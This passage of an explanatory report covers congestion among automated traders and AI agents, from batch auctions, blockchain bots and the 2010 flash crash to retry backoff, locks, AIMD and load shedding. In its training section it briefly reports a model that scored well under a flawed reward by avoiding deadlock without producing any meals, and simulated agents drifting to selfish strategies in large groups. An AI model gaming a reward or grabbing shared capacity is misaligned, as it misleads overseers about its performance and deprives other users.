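Budish, Cramton and Shim want exchanges to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then carry out all the trades at the single price where supply meets demand.

This would weaken the race in two ways. A ten-microsecond lead would matter only if the news came in the last ten microseconds of a batch, or one ten-thousandth of its length. Firms that saw the news in the same batch would also have to compete on price. In the example of the £100 offer, they would bid the price up towards £101, and most of the gain would go to the firm that had made the offer.

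One objection is that the problem is too small to justify rebuilding markets that already work well. Aquilina and colleagues' data show that sniping is widespread, although a lobbyist for high-speed traders, whom they quote, called this a myth. But they also acknowledge that electronic trading has made investing much cheaper overall. Cutting a 0.03% trading cost by 17% would save a pension fund a meaningful amount, but it would save almost nothing for someone who buys shares twice a year.

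Adoption is a bigger obstacle. American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. If only one switched to batches, prices elsewhere would keep moving while its customers waited. Exchanges also have little reason to switch first, because they make their money from selling data and speed rather than trading fees, according to *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a16z crypto's summary of a talk by Budish.

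In a letter to the CFTC, the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also say that batches should make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be available at each price. That is plausible for a crash that starts when buyers are briefly missing. But if every program is trying to sell, a batch collects their orders and gives them the same low price.

### Bidding for a place in the block

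Collecting orders in batches doesn't end a race if the system still processes them one by one. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes an example on Ethereum, a blockchain on which people can trade digital tokens. At the time, Ethereum grouped transactions into a block about every 15 seconds. Miners, the computers that assembled blocks, chose the order of transactions within each one and usually put the highest fee first. Traders therefore competed on fees as well as speed.

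In November 2018, somebody offered to buy a token at ten times its market price, apparently by mistake. Two bots competed to buy the token cheaply and sell it to this person for a profit of about $267. Together they sent 85 bids in under 14 seconds, each bot raising the fee it offered. The winning bid came after five seconds and cost about $5. The other bot's transaction also went into the block and failed, but still cost about $1.50. Both bots kept bidding for more than eight seconds after the winning bid, and the last bid was 66 times as high.

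The race used little capacity. Only two of the 85 bids took up room in the block, because a new bid on Ethereum replaces the sender's previous one. The losing transaction stopped early and used less than a third as much computation as the winning one.

Across nearly 139,000 trades of this kind, the winning bots' median profit was 65% of revenue. Most opportunities attracted only one bot, and Daian and colleagues suspect that rival bots had come to avoid bidding too aggressively. The simple model, in which competitors spend the full value of the prize, describes the worst case.

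### Blocks full of failed attempts

Newer blockchains have very low fees and keep pending transactions private. The privacy prevents bots from trading ahead of ordinary users, but it also means a bot can't see a price gap until the block is finished, and by then a competitor has usually taken the profit. So bots send transactions blindly. Each transaction checks prices as it runs, trades if it finds a gap and otherwise does nothing.

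Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* describes a bot on Base, a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum. MEV is the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. The bot made about 350 failed attempts for every successful trade. One successful trade earned $0.12 and cost $0.02 in fees. A trade needs about 200,000 units of gas, the measure of computation on these networks, but the bot used about 130 million per success when the failures are included.

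Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base raised the computation it handled from 15 million units of gas per second to 26 million. The useful part, excluding failed attempts, stayed at about 12 million. In the earlier formula, goodput = C/(1 + w), the waste per unit of useful work (w) rose from 0.25 to about 1.2, and failed attempts used up nearly all the new capacity.

Of everything in these markets, the bots on Base come closest to a clogged door. Their failed attempts take shared capacity from people outside the race, and each bot has good reason to send more of them. But as capacity grew, useful work levelled off instead of falling, so the bots didn't make Base slower in the strict sense.

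The cost of failed attempts also limits the waste. A bot that earns ten cents after 350 failures breaks even if each failure costs about three hundredths of a cent. If fees rise or profits shrink, the bot has to make fewer attempts or stop. Useful work on Base started to grow again after February 2025, as speculative trading died down. A client stuck in a retry storm usually pays nothing for another attempt, so cost does not limit its retries.

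Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* found that these attempts used around a quarter of the gas on Base and on Arbitrum, a similar network, throughout 2025. Flashbots reports a higher figure, 56%, for Base in February of that year, which was probably close to the peak. The bot Flashbots describes may also have been unusually wasteful, because *Blockspace Under Pressure* estimates that 6% to 12% of attempts lead to a trade.

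Paying for priority hasn't replaced this behaviour. *When Priority Fails* (2025) attributes more than 80% of the failed and reversed transactions on networks of this type to bots looking for price gaps. The bots rarely offered higher fees and instead sent duplicate transactions, probably because a higher fee doesn't reliably buy an earlier place on a very fast network.

### What changed on Base

The best evidence from a live market in 2026 comes from *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026), which followed bots on Base from June 2025 to February 2026. It distinguishes bots that find a trade before sending one transaction from bots that probe by sending many. Probing bots accounted for 23% of this kind of trading but 95% of the failed attempts, and they used 20% of all gas.

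During this period, Base divided its blocks into smaller slices, each with its own order. Transactions that check many prices are heavy, and the heaviest no longer fit in the first slice. In Wu and Öz's model, probing survives only if

η × (value per dollar spent on probing) > (value per dollar spent on targeted trading)

where η (eta) is the chance that a heavy transaction still gets into the earliest slice where it could make a profit. Suppose probing finds 1.5 times as much value per dollar. It then pays as long as η is above two-thirds, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 would wipe it out.

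The results broadly agree with the model. After the change, bots that scanned many prices lost ground to leaner ones. A wave of new tokens in September brought the scanning bots back for a while. Base then raised its minimum fee, which drove out bots that found too few trades to cover the cost of their failed attempts. By the end, failed attempts used a smaller share of the network.

Budish, Cramton and Shim recommend longer batches for stock markets, where traders all see the same prices and compete to react first. Smaller slices helped on Base, where the problem is different. Bots there probe because they can't see current prices, and smaller slices give them fresher information, so they have less to guess. Wu and Öz can't tell how much of the shift came from this and how much from heavy transactions not fitting. Öz works at Flashbots, which develops auctions meant to replace probing, although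 the measures that worked here were slices and fees.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

The best-known market accident involving automated trading, on May 6, 2010, had less to do with racing. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, the American stock market regulator, published their findings on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length and adds an analysis of every trade in the market where it started.

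At 2:32 pm, when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, so the program could sell faster without any new buyers.

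It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-speed traders and market makers bought some of them, but their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000, so at least 29,000 had to go to others. Some buyers protected themselves by selling shares at the same time, which spread the pressure to the stock market. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's level.

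Ross and colleagues cite the crash as a case of similar algorithms acting together. The official account only partly supports this, since one very large seller triggered it. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that high-speed traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Correlated orders mattered more in individual shares, where falling prices set off many small investors' stop-loss orders (instructions to sell if a price drops to a certain level). Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

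The market was overloaded, but trading didn't slow down. Volume rose as prices fell, so sellers got out quickly but at terrible prices. Unlike people who push too hard at a door and lose time, sellers who push too hard in a market with few buyers lose money, and a patient seller can do much better.

### Five seconds without trades

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. It acts when a chain of stop-loss orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened with an auction at a single price. The pause and reopening were in effect one batch auction, 50 times as long as the batches that Budish, Cramton and Shim propose.

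Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb. By 3:08 pm the E-mini was almost back to where it had been before the fall. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to provide the missing offers. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. But the fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell when trading resumed, so the recovery didn't depend on the sale being finished. This makes a shortage of buyers the more likely problem.

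The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule to halt trading in a share on all American exchanges for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010)).

Such circuit breakers should work well when buyers exist but need time to notice a bargain. They do little if the bad news is true, and a trader who expects a halt may rush to sell before it starts. They also depend on traders using the break to reconsider, and programs that reread the same news with the same model may submit the same orders again.

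### Seven models and 64 scenarios

Ross and colleagues tested how similarly language models trade. They gave seven models 64 scenarios with different prices, recent trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, and averaged five answers from each model per scenario. A model should buy a share priced below its true value, so the researchers first removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value. They then compared what was left, such as reactions to a trend or an analyst's tone.

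If the leftover part has variance σ² in a single model and an average correlation of ρ between models, the average of N models has variance

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The second term is a floor, as with correlated requests. Ross and colleagues measured σ² = 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, which makes ρ about 0.48:

| Models averaged | Variance if independent | Variance as measured or implied |
|---|---|---|
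| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0105 | 0.0155 |
| 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0114 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Eight models remove almost half the variance, and the next 92 remove hardly any more.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. Two models' average score on general ability tests, together with whether they came from the same company, explained 47% or 58% of the differences between pairs, depending on the test. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself, which suggests that buying from several companies may not provide much variety. But the 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 separate measurements would be, because they all come from seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could have a large effect.

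### Good information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues then put language models in a simulated market for one share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. With all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as language models replaced the random traders. Agreement helped here, unlike in the minority game, where agents lose by agreeing, because the models were right about which way the price should go.

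The size of the models' orders seems to have affected the average error more than their general ability did. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite reacted most strongly to price gaps and left an average error of 1.33 when all the traders were language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, traded more cautiously and left an error of 2.10. Only three models were tested, so this is weak evidence at most.

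In another test, every agent received eight comments each round, all claiming that the share's true value was 25% to 30% lower than the displayed figure. The pricing error now grew with the share of language models, and reached five to seven times the baseline when all the traders were language models. Only 42% to 68% of orders moved the price in the right direction, depending on the model, compared with all of them when the commentary was harmless.

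This shows that the models were gullible, but it isn't surprising that they were wrong together, because the researchers gave all of them the same unanimous story. People who believed it would have sold too. The random traders did better only because they ignored all information, true or false. Real investors can check other sources, and some profit from betting against a false rumour.

Congestion has little to do with either result. All the orders went through, and the price moved freely to the wrong level. Adding capacity or slowing every agent down wouldn't help if the agents still believed the commentary. The closest crowd behaviour is herding towards an exit that turns out to be locked.

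The simulation also can't show whether having more agents is more dangerous, because it varied the agents' share of the market, not their number. Its price rule divides the total order by the number of traders, so the market automatically gets deeper as traders are added.

### One headline and 400 agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) looked at the number of agents. They gave three recent models a fake headline, and all three sold everything they held. The models did the same when given the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. They then simulated a market with agents that made the same decisions. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run because all the sell orders arrived within a single decision cycle.

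When the researchers simulated a fall the size of the 2010 crash, adding 400 agents that sold as prices dropped deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%, even without false news.

The trading pause that American exchanges now use for large shares didn't start in any of 300 simulated runs with a fake headline. Two safeguards outside the language model, an automatic freeze on the agents' orders and a hard limit on losses, did prevent both kinds of damage. This is a serious reason not to rely on exchange-wide pauses alone, though the result depends on how many other buyers are in the simulation and how quickly they react.

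Language-model agents now trade with real money too. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood, an American broker for small investors, had more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the SEC 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by such agents. The risk of herding depends on more than the number of accounts. A few hundred agents that share a model and a news feed and have large holdings in one thinly traded share could do more harm than 150,000 small accounts that trade different things for different reasons.

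## Rules an individual agent can follow

In the simulated market, limits on the agents' own orders prevented a crash. Engineers have similar rules for programs that share servers, files and APIs, and each rule removes a particular kind of wasted work. A developer can write a rule into the model's prompt or build it into the harness, the ordinary software that sends the model's requests and runs its tools.

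### Spreading out the retries

Backoff with jitter reduces refused requests and message collisions. After a failure, the agent waits before it tries again, and it doubles the wait after each further failure (exponential backoff). It also makes part of each wait random (jitter), so agents that failed together don't all retry at the same time.

Suppose 100 agents send a request in the same second to a service that accepts 20 a second and refuses the rest:

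| Wait after a refusal | Requests sent | Refusals | Last agent served after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2 seconds each time | 300 | 200 | 8 s |
| 1, 2, 4, then 8 seconds | 300 | 200 | 15 s |
| A random time up to 8 seconds | about 180 | about 80 | about 8 s |

If refused agents all wait the same fixed time, they return together, so the service gets 80 requests in one second and none in the next. Doubling the wait without randomness causes just as many refusals and takes nearly twice as long. With random waits, about ten agents return each second, which the service can handle.

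The difference is larger on a channel where simultaneous messages destroy each other. If ten stations collide and all wait exactly three slots after each collision, they will collide forever. If each instead picks one of the next ten slots at random, about four get through. If the other six then choose among 20 slots, four or five of them get through, so the longer wait also helps here.

This problem occurred in *ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of software that switches to a backup model provider when the main one fails. When 100 threads switched at once to a provider that allowed 15 requests a minute, the provider refused most of them, and they tried again exactly two seconds later. At that rate, they would make about 3,000 attempts a minute. Exponential backoff with jitter ended the crashes. Jitter alone would only have spread the attempts more evenly, so the longer waits must have accounted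 for much of the improvement. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of such failures, lists the same problem and remedy, but its evidence comes from the same tests.

Brooker (2015), who popularised the method, notes in *Jitter* that his original article, *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, was about optimistic concurrency control, the scheme Cursor tried after its lock. According to an update to that article, most of AWS's software development kits supported the method by May 2023. Many agents may therefore already back off without their developers having thought about it.

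Small details can undo the benefit. Agyemang and colleagues use this formula in HiveMind, their proxy for groups of coding agents:

wait = min(longest wait, base × 2^k + a random time between 0 and base)

Here k grows with each failure. With a base of one second, agents at k = 4 all return within the same second, between 16 and 17 seconds later. Once they reach the longest wait, the random part disappears. HiveMind also sends all retries through one queue, which prevents a new surge, but 100 independent agents using the same formula could still arrive together. The same can happen when a server gives every refused client the same 30-second wait. An agent should treat that time as a minimum and add a random amount.

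### A budget for retries

Backoff delays retries but doesn't always make them rarer. In the retry-storm example, a long outage would still have led to 320 attempts a second, however long the waits were. (An agent that makes one request at a time does reduce its load, because it sends nothing else while it waits.)

A retry budget directly limits the number of retries. In a simple version, an agent gains a tenth of a credit for each new request and uses a whole credit for each retry. When it has no credit left, it reports the failure instead of retrying. Retries then stay at about 10% of new requests, which was low enough for the server in that example to recover.

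An AI agent's retry budget has to cover repeated calls by the model as well as retries by the harness. In the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on financial research, the harness retried rate-limited calls up to eight times, with backoff and jitter. But the models sometimes kept calling a failing tool, which was the usual reason a conversation outgrew the model's context window. If a model repeats a call five times and the harness tries each one nine times (one attempt plus eight retries), the service receives 45 requests, even though the harness stayed within its limit for each call.

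Some errors aren't worth retrying at all. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends a different response for each kind:

| Error | Response |
|---|---|
| Rate limit with a wait of a minute or less | Wait the stated time, then retry within a small budget |
| Rate limit with a longer wait | Switch to another model or stop |
| Overloaded provider | Back off, then switch to a backup after two or three tries |
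| No credit left on the account | Never retry |

Switching to a backup makes sense for one agent, but if every agent has the same backup, as the 100 threads in *ContinuityBench* did, switching just moves the problem to that backup.

A retry budget of zero would be a mistake. Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 mock agents with different parts of HiveMind switched off. All 11 finished with everything on, but seven failed without retries, and nine failed when the proxy only capped the number of simultaneous requests. The mock agents give up at the first fatal error, which makes retries look especially valuable. Results also varied between runs, and the full system lost two of the 11 agents in another test of the same scenario. A difference of one or two agents therefore means little, but a difference of seven is harder to attribute to chance.

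### Requests that are safe to repeat

When a request times out, the agent can't tell whether the server did the work. If the agent asks again, the server may do it twice, which wastes capacity and could charge a customer twice.

A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, while raising it by one degree isn't. Developers can make almost any action idempotent with a key:

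1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a unique key for the action.
2. It sends the same key with every retry.
3. The server stores the key with the result.
4. If the key arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of repeating the work.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed standard for agents' access to tools, recommends that an agent retrying an action that changes data reuse the original request's idempotency key, which lets the server recognize the retry. The harness should manage the key, because the model may word the retry slightly differently and create a new key. The server would then treat the retry as a second request.

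With idempotency keys, retries still arrive, but looking up a stored result usually takes much less work than producing it again. The keys also make the other rules safer, because an agent can give up on a slow reply and ask again later without risking a duplicate.

### Locks that expire

If an agent disappears without releasing a lock, an expiry time limits how long the others wait. Better prompts didn't fix this problem at Cursor. An agent might take the lock for 60 seconds and renew it every 20 seconds while it works. If the agent crashes, the others wait at most a minute.

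The harness can handle renewal and release without involving the model. HiveMind similarly frees each request slot as soon as the reply ends or fails.

The hard part is choosing how long a lock should last, because one step of an agent's work may take seconds or many minutes. A crashed agent blocks the others until its lock expires, but a lock that is too short can expire while its owner is still working, and two agents may then change the same file. A common safeguard is to number the locks in order and have the file system reject changes made under an older number. Renewing locks also creates extra work, which became a problem in the AWS outage of October 2025.

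Expiry also ends deadlocks, but agents can prevent many of them by always taking locks in a fixed order.

### Five philosophers and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models follow such a rule, using a classic puzzle in which five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat until someone puts a fork down.

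When the philosophers moved simultaneously, GPT-5.2 ended up in a deadlock in 25% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Players that moved at random did so in 13%, although with only 20 games, GPT-5.2's result isn't clearly different from chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then gave Gemini different instructions:

| Instruction | Games with a deadlock | Meals in 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and the goal only | 90% | 4.4 |
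| Sometimes wait a turn or two | 0% | 8.3 |
| Think about what your neighbours will do | 5% | 17.6 |
| Take the forks in a fixed order | 0% | 22 |

The instruction to wait prevented deadlocks, but the group ate slightly fewer meals than the random players, who ate about nine. The fixed order worked much better because it prevented deadlocks without leaving forks unused, although the group shared the meals less evenly than under the other instructions.

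Models can also wait too much. When the philosophers took turns, Claude Opus 4.5 stalled in 60% of games, and about 36% of its moves in those games were waits. Gemini waited 11% of the time and never stalled.

Prompting worked here but not at Cursor, perhaps because the philosophers had only four possible actions and were reminded of the forks' status each round. Cursor's agents had to remember a lock during long programming tasks.

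### Asking at random

Random access, the baseline in the bar games, keeps agents from all asking at once. Each agent asks with probability C/N, so it needs to know both the number of places, C, and the number of agents, N. With 20 places and 100 agents, the right probability is 20%. If every agent thinks there are 50 agents, each asks 40% of the time and 40 requests arrive for 20 places. If they think there are 200, half the places stay empty.

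In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested a version with two servers. Nine agents each had one last chance to get a job done. Server A could take six jobs and server B could take two. If each agent chose A with 74% probability, the group would finish an average of 7.4 jobs out of a possible 8. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A and finished about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and finished 4.9.

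Telling the agents how many rivals they had didn't solve this. Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time. GPT-6 Luna chose A more often with one layout of the status report and less often with another, so the effects cancelled out.

A rule that covered every agent worked better. Each agent received a private random number and was told to choose B if the number was below 0.22 and A otherwise. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this exactly and finished 7.46 jobs on average. A rule that covers only some agents can make things worse. When only the agents with low numbers were given the rule and the others were free to choose, Haiku finished 7.33 jobs, but Luna dropped from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of its free agents also chose B.

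Even without the rule, a private number with no explanation raised Sol's result from 6.00 to 7.50 jobs, whereas agents in the earlier minority-game test had made little use of their private numbers. The numbers had to differ within the group to help. When all nine Sol agents saw the same number, they finished 5.12 jobs, fewer than with no number.

Ezaki and colleagues also gave agents the option to wait, but the agents almost never used it. In one test, all 16 agents went to the larger server, the ten it refused all switched to the smaller one, and the remaining eight all switched back. The work took four rounds when two would have been enough. But agents faced no penalty for being refused and the deadline was close, so the test doesn't show whether these models would wait when waiting is the better choice.

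### Growing slowly and cutting sharply

An agent can gradually reach a fair share of the capacity without knowing the total capacity or how many other agents are using it. Under additive increase/multiplicative decrease (AIMD), each agent raises its rate by a fixed amount while the system has room and cuts it by a fixed proportion, such as half, when the system is overloaded. This reduces the amount of traffic the system drops. Each agent needs only a yes-or-no signal of overload.

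Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, showed why this combination leads to equal shares. Suppose two agents hold 80 and 20 units of a capacity of 100. Each adds one unit at a time, and both halve their rate when the total passes 100:

| Overload | Just before the cut | Just after the cut | Difference after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
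| First | 81 and 21 | 40.5 and 10.5 | 30 |
| Second | 65.5 and 35.5 | 32.8 and 17.8 | 15 |
| Third | 57.8 and 42.8 | 28.9 and 21.4 | 7.5 |
| Fourth | 53.9 and 46.4 | 26.9 and 23.2 | 3.75 |

The difference between the agents stays the same while they grow, because both add the same amount. Each cut halves that difference. If they cut by a fixed amount instead, the difference would stay at 60. If they grew and shrank by the same percentages, one would always have four times as much as the other.

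Cutting use by half leaves some capacity unused, because total use swings between about 50 and 100 units. Cutting by a tenth would keep total use above 90, but it would take 24 cuts instead of four to bring the difference below 5.

Chiu and Jain assume that all users get the same signal at the same time. Gorinsky and Vin (2002) call this unrealistic and report that TCP, the internet protocol that uses a form of AIMD, does not settle on equal shares in practice. AIMD can also be slow to use capacity that suddenly becomes available. In *Exploring Congestion Control*, Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) simulated a connection whose capacity kept changing. AIMD used 97% of the capacity for new data under one pattern of changes but only 52% under another, where a rule that cut by a fixed amount used 96%. They chose the patterns to favour different rules, so the figures show how much results can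 vary, not what is typical.

A single agent that makes one request at a time has few concurrent requests to cut, so AIMD is more useful in a harness that runs many agents. HiveMind adds half a slot when replies are fast enough and halves the number of slots after an error. One of 11 mock agents failed without this feature and none failed with it, which is weak evidence that it helps. The controller that kept agents from overfilling a model's cache works similarly and has much stronger results.

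### Fire ants that turn back

Fire ants manage traffic without a central signal. Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues filmed groups of 30 ants digging a tunnel about two ants wide (*Collective clog control*, 2018). A few ants did most of the work. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone works equally and close to 1 if one individual does nearly everything, ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 over 48 hours.

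The idle ants could dig. When the researchers removed the five busiest ants, others took over. The five that were busiest after the removal had accounted for only about 10% of the activity before it. Tunnel growth per ant went from 0.58 mm to 0.67 mm, a rise well within the variation between trials, but digging clearly didn't collapse.

Aguilar and colleagues found that idleness among ants makes tunnel clogs rarer, and that the remaining clogs break up sooner when ants turn back from a blocked tunnel. In their simulations, small groups dug fastest when every ant worked all the time. In large groups, constant work filled the tunnel, and digging was faster when some ants worked more than others. If ants never turned back, a group of more than four could permanently block a tunnel two ants wide.

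The researchers then tried three rules on groups of two to four digging robots, with three trials per setting. When every robot returned to the tunnel immediately, adding a fourth caused more clogs and sharply increased energy use. Robots that turned back when they couldn't reach the digging site did best in a pair. Giving the robots unequal chances of entering kept the tunnel less crowded and saved energy. These groups were very small, but the researchers could change the rule while keeping the robots and tunnel the same.

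A simulated ant can learn its workload from its own experience, without counting its rivals. In one model, an ant becomes about 11% more likely to enter after a successful trip, up to a maximum, and 10% less likely after a blocked one. Groups that started with equal workloads ended up with about half the ants idle.

AIMD pushes agents towards equal shares, but this rule rewards early success and makes shares unequal. Unequal shares are fine for ants from one nest, and for a company whose agents all work on the same project. People who each pay for their own agent would object if theirs was left idle.

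### Why restraint may not last

An agent that ignores the rule can gain while the others cut back. Suppose two agents start with 50 units each and follow AIMD, except that one never cuts back. After four overloads, that agent has 80 units and the other has about 11.

Some rules are more tempting to break than others. Idempotency keys protect an agent's own user from paying twice. Expiring locks are little burden to a working agent, and backing off helps an agent whose provider counts refused requests towards its limit. When one owner runs all the agents, as with the 11 on one account, the owner benefits from making them take turns. The temptation is strongest when agents with different owners share a fixed capacity.

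Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated how restraint might disappear. They asked three small, recent models for strategies that were either selfish or good for the group, and had each model turn its strategies into code. Then 512 simulated users played in groups and tended to copy the models and attitudes of users who earned more. The table gives the group's final result, where 0% is the worst possible and 100% the best:

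| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster together | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, at least 81% of users ended up with selfish strategies. Small groups did better partly because some happened to contain only cooperative players, who earned so much that others copied them.

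The incentive to contribute also changed with group size. In the first game, the fund doubles each contribution and shares it equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it put in in a group of four, but only about 3% in a group of 64. An agent therefore loses more by showing restraint in the larger group. That is realistic for a shared API, though, where one agent's restraint barely changes its own waiting time. Willis and colleagues also cite a real case in which AI crawlers competing for training data brought down small code-hosting sites.

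### Enforcement, training and repeated dealings

Building the rule into the harness works well among agents with the same owner. HiveMind cut the high failure rate among its mock agents to 18% or less without changing the agents, because all their requests had to go through its proxy. But the owner decides whether to install the proxy, and a company that gains from retrying faster than its competitors can switch it off. Such enforcement therefore prevents accidental crowding but doesn't remove the incentive to grab capacity. Defaults in widely used software may still help, since many developers never change them.

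Training models to show restraint would be harder for users to undo, but the reward has to measure the right thing. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on the fork puzzle. After training, the model produced 0.008 meals per round, down from 0.020, and had more deadlocks. The reward included a bonus for avoiding deadlock even if nobody ate, and another model, Mistral-Small 24B, scored 0.827 without producing a meal. This was one training run with a flawed reward, so it is weak evidence of what better training could achieve. But a model trained only to avoid conflict could learn to leave capacity unused.

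Agents that deal with each other repeatedly have a selfish reason to hold back, because others can punish them later. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that shared a network or competed in a market tended to cooperate when their goals covered several rounds and the prompt didn't present the game as zero-sum. Their written reasoning often appealed to fairness.

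However, the games that Willis and colleagues used also lasted 20 rounds, and cooperation still collapsed in large groups. Their players knew only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, not which ones, so a player could punish a selfish rival only by cooperating less with everyone. Clients of a shared API usually know even less about each other. The company that runs the API can see which account sends each request, so it can much more easily punish accounts that take too much.

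## Limits, prices and layouts imposed on the whole system

The rules in the previous section work only while the agents' owners choose to follow them. Whoever runs a shared system can go further by limiting how much comes in, limiting what each user takes, charging for use, or changing the system's layout. These measures need different information and put the cost on different people:

| Measure | What the operator must know | Who waits or goes without | How it tends to fail |
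|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on entry | How much the system can carry | Late arrivals and low priorities | A badly set limit, or traffic that goes round the gate |
| Limit per user | Who each user is | Heavy users | One user poses as many |
| Price | What delay costs the others | People who can't pay | Need and money don't match, or bidders keep the price low |
| Layout or capacity | How users will respond | Depends on the layout | Everyone crowds into the new part |

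### The ramp meters of Minneapolis and St Paul

In autumn 2000, Minnesota switched off about 430 ramp meters, the traffic lights that let cars onto a freeway at a controlled rate. Some drivers doubted that the meters helped, so the state legislature had ordered a test. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001) compared five weeks with the meters on to five weeks with them off.

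Without meters, the freeways carried 14% less traffic at peak times, and peak speeds fell by about seven miles an hour. Flow and speed drop together when a road has more cars on it than the density at which it carries the most traffic. Some drivers had moved their trips to other hours, which could explain part of the drop in traffic, but fewer cars alone should have made the remaining traffic faster.

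With the ramp meters off, drivers saved 2.3 minutes of waiting at the ramp but lost 2.5 minutes on a typical nine-mile stretch. Cambridge Systematics put the meters' benefits at about $40 million a year. Shorter average trips accounted for only $247,000 of that, and fewer unexpected delays accounted for far more. There were 476 peak-period crashes with the meters off, compared with the 377 expected from the usual seasonal pattern. The study had no comparison city, so these figures depend on how well it adjusted for the season.

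Only 54% of peak travellers in the study area regularly passed through a working ramp meter. Many of the others joined the freeway further out, so they benefited from faster traffic without waiting at a meter. After the test, the state brought the meters back for fewer hours and let cars through more quickly. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that traffic and safety stayed worse than under full metering, but the share of commuters who wanted a complete shutdown fell from 21% to 14%.

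### Why agents held outside can gain

Suppose 20 stations share a slotted ALOHA channel and each sends in 10% of slots. Collisions are so common that only 27% of slots deliver a message, or 1.35% per station. If a gatekeeper admits only ten stations at a time and regularly swaps the two groups, messages get through in 39% of slots. Each station is then silent half the time, but its average rises to 1.94% of slots, 43% more than before.

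This works because 20 stations were past the point where the channel's output peaks. If there had been ten to begin with, shutting out five would have cut output from 39% to 33%. The excluded stations also have to stay quiet, because the gate would achieve nothing if they kept sending entry requests over the same channel.

A limit on how many agents can run at once can cause deadlock, because one agent often depends on another. If ten planners fill all ten places and each needs a worker that hasn't been admitted, none of them can finish. An operator can avoid this by admitting whole teams together or reserving some places for workers.

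Agents don't seem to be good at limiting how much work they take on. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a system using the model GLM-5.3 had to manage many tasks on a machine with limited memory. It succeeded on 44.4% of a heavy workload when the tasks arrived gradually and 29.9% when they all arrived at once. In the second case, it claimed tasks much sooner and exceeded its memory allowance in 7 of 15 trials, compared with 2 when tasks arrived gradually. Taking on too much at once is a plausible cause of the worse results, though the sample is small.

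*TenonAgent* (2026) controls admission with separate software, which makes some agents wait and slows others down. Its tests used ten-second bursts that demanded up to 8.6 times the machine's memory. When the agents' demands peaked together, many ran out of memory without this control, but none failed with it. Admission control can smooth out a short burst like this, but if demand stays above capacity, the queue keeps growing.

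The right limit also changes as agents' histories get longer, which is why Chen and colleagues adjust theirs while the agents run.

### Refusing work early

Load shedding means refusing some requests when a server is overloaded, so that it can answer the rest in time. AWS uses it to keep goodput steady as load rises. The server has to decide how many requests to accept, and slides from a USENIX conference suggest working this out from Little's law:

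requests in progress = throughput × response time

A server that completes 100 requests a second, each in 0.2 seconds, has 20 in progress at a time. If it accepts only ten at a time, it can complete at most 50 a second and rejects requests while half its capacity is idle. If it accepts 200, each takes two seconds, and clients that wait only one second give up before they get a response.

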